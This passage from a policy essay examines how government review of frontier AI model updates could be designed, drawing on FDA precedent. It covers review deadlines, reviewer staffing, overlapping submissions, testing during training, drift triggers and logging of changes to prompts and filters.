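A deadline for reviewers would make the wait predictable, but the rules also have to specify what happens if the reviewers miss it. The June order limits government access to 30 days but sets no firm deadline for officials to decide whether a model is covered. Ball argues that without a published standard, officials will always find it easier to refuse.

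Under a 1938 US law, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days, so silence counted as approval. In the early 1960s the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the US market by repeatedly finding its application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. Congress changed the law in 1962 so that silence no longer counted as approval, and gave the FDA 180 days to decide on each application.

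If a product is approved automatically when the review deadline passes, an overworked reviewer can let a dangerous one through by running out of time. A careful reviewer may stop the clock, as Kelsey did, but then the deadline gives companies less certainty than it appears to. If a product instead stays blocked until officials approve it, a company can wait indefinitely because the rules don't force officials to decide.

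What happens when a reviewer misses a deadline could depend on the type of change. A lab could release a fix to a hosted model if the reviewer has not objected by the deadline, since the lab can undo a mistake. Some moderate manufacturing changes to drugs already work this way, with 30 days for the FDA to object. For published weights or a large jump in capability, the lab should probably have to wait for approval. To limit abuse, reviewers could be allowed to pause the review period only once, with written reasons, and the agency could publish total waiting times that include the pause.

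The FDA's record suggests that deadlines without enough staff can produce hurried approvals. Quick reviews require enough staff that some are idle at times. Suppose six labs each submit two updates a month, and each update takes a team of reviewers five working days. That is 60 team-days of work, which is all that three teams can do in a month of 20 working days. Three teams would still fall behind, because labs often release models within days of one another and a team can't recover the days it spent idle before the rush. With a fourth team, the reviewers would be busy 75% of the time on average and could catch up.

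### More than one submission at a time

Letting a lab submit a second version while the first is still under review is one of the easiest improvements to make. With a 30-day review, a lab could release every two weeks instead of about once a month, though each version would still come out 30 days after it was submitted.

The second version usually builds on the first, so if reviewers reject the first, they may have wasted their time on the second. Software teams avoid this by applying an urgent fix to the last approved version instead of the pending one. Reviewers then need to examine only the fix.

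Correcting a flaw while an update is under review is harder with AI models than with ordinary software, because a lab can't copy a correction from one set of weights to another as reliably as an engineer copies a few lines of code. The lab may have to retrain both the approved version and the pending one, and test the correction twice. If retraining takes two weeks, the second run could add another two weeks of expensive computing. Labs might accept this cost for a serious flaw but not for a minor one.

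Allowing reviews to overlap does not help a regulator that lacks reviewers or secure places to run models. If having several reviews open slows each one, every lab waits longer. A limit of two or three open submissions per lab, with fixes exempt, would prevent one company from filling the queue.

### Letting reviewers in during training

Reviewers could start work during large training runs, which last for months. In Salvador's plan, the agency and the developer agree on the tests while the model is still training, and the developer regularly evaluates saved copies of the unfinished model. After training, the developer submits each piece of evidence as soon as it is ready instead of all at the end. By contrast, each phase of drug trials can need its own review of up to 30 days before it begins. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also recommends testing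 both during and after training, partly to identify threats earlier.

Suppose a full set of tests takes 30 days. If reviewers can do 20 days' worth on an unfinished model and need to repeat five days' worth on the final one, the wait after training falls from 30 days to 15. Total testing time rises to 35 days, so the shorter wait doesn't depend on less scrutiny.

Early tests of an unfinished model can mislead reviewers. Much of a model's behavior comes from the last stages of training, and developers often finish the safeguards last. Early access is therefore more useful for measuring a model's capabilities than for finding out how easily someone could misuse the finished product. It also does little for small updates, because a two-week retraining leaves little room to start early. For those updates, having accounts, test programs and computers ready before the lab needs them would save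 the most time.

More access also means more people who could leak or steal a valuable model. Reviewers who spend months inside a company may also come to see things its way. The AI Now Institute raises a related worry about the FDA, which relies on industry fees and has to submit its budgets to the companies that pay them. Rotating reviewers among labs would help keep them independent, but they would lose some of the knowledge that lets them work quickly.

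If labs instead submit models just before release, as White House officials have encouraged them to do, almost all the testing adds to the wait.

### A full review when small changes add up

Ten updates that each change 1% of a model's decisions outside the declared area could together change almost 10% of them, even though each update might pass its own test. A drift trigger would require a full review once the model differed from the last fully reviewed version by more than a set limit, however small the latest update. The method in *Where Did the Update Go?* covers both single updates and series of updates.

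Some AI developers' safety policies already contain such triggers, but the developers can remove them. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of unannounced changes to developers' safety frameworks, reports that a trigger based on a fourfold increase in effective computing power disappeared. A company can have good reasons to drop a crude measure, but if the purpose is to catch gradual change, the company whose product is changing should not be able to remove the trigger quietly. Ball's auditors would face the same problem, because they would be checking labs against documents the labs can rewrite.

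A capability threshold can miss worsening behavior, so the trigger for review should also include a time limit. A full review after a measured change or six months, whichever comes first, would cover most cases but would cause some unnecessary reviews.

Labs would probably respond to the drift limit by saving risky changes for just after a full review, when they have the most room under the limit, or by avoiding a useful fix that would push them over it. Letting customers keep using the model and the lab keep releasing fixes during the full review can prevent labs from avoiding useful fixes. Reviewers would then order a rollback only if they found something seriously wrong. As the Sprint Fidelis heart lead showed, a drift review cannot replace checks on individual updates.

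### Prompts, filters and other unreviewed channels

If reviewers examined only the weights, labs could still change other parts of the system without review, just as CrowdStrike could change its data files without certification. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that an AI system's abilities increasingly come from the software and tools around the model, and from how much computing power it can use on each answer. A model with the same weights can do noticeably more if the company lets it think for longer.

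Requiring approval for every filter change would be much worse than exempting these changes from review. Labs adjust filters in response to attacks, sometimes within hours, and a 30-day wait would leave each newly discovered attack working for a month. The wait would also remove the stopgaps that make it safe to review a permanent fix properly.

A lighter arrangement would require the lab to keep an unalterable log of the exact weights, prompts, filters and settings in use at any time. Reviewers could read the log and test the live product without warning. The lab would try each change on a small group of users first, unless it was responding to an attack, and would have to notify the regulator before weakening a safeguard. Strengthening a safeguard would need only a log entry, since the main danger is that the model refuses too much, and customers will quickly complain about that.

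*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) takes a stricter approach for AI agents that handle credit decisions. It freezes the weights and allows changes only to the surrounding software (the harness). Each change must come from a fixed set of edits and pass a fixed test, and the system logs every acceptance and rejection. A bank could therefore describe all the possible changes to a regulator before deploying the agent. The paper tested the idea in a simulation without a real model. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant could hardly list every edit it might need, but a lab could use the same method for the most important parts of its product, such as the filter against biological misuse.

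Reviewers can't tell which changes matter from a log alone, even a complete one. A one-word edit to a system prompt may do nothing, or it may change how the model handles every medical question. The best check is probably to regularly run the tests used for new weights on the whole product, whether or not the lab has reported a change. If the results shift but the log lists only trivial edits, reviewers can start by asking the lab about that mismatch.
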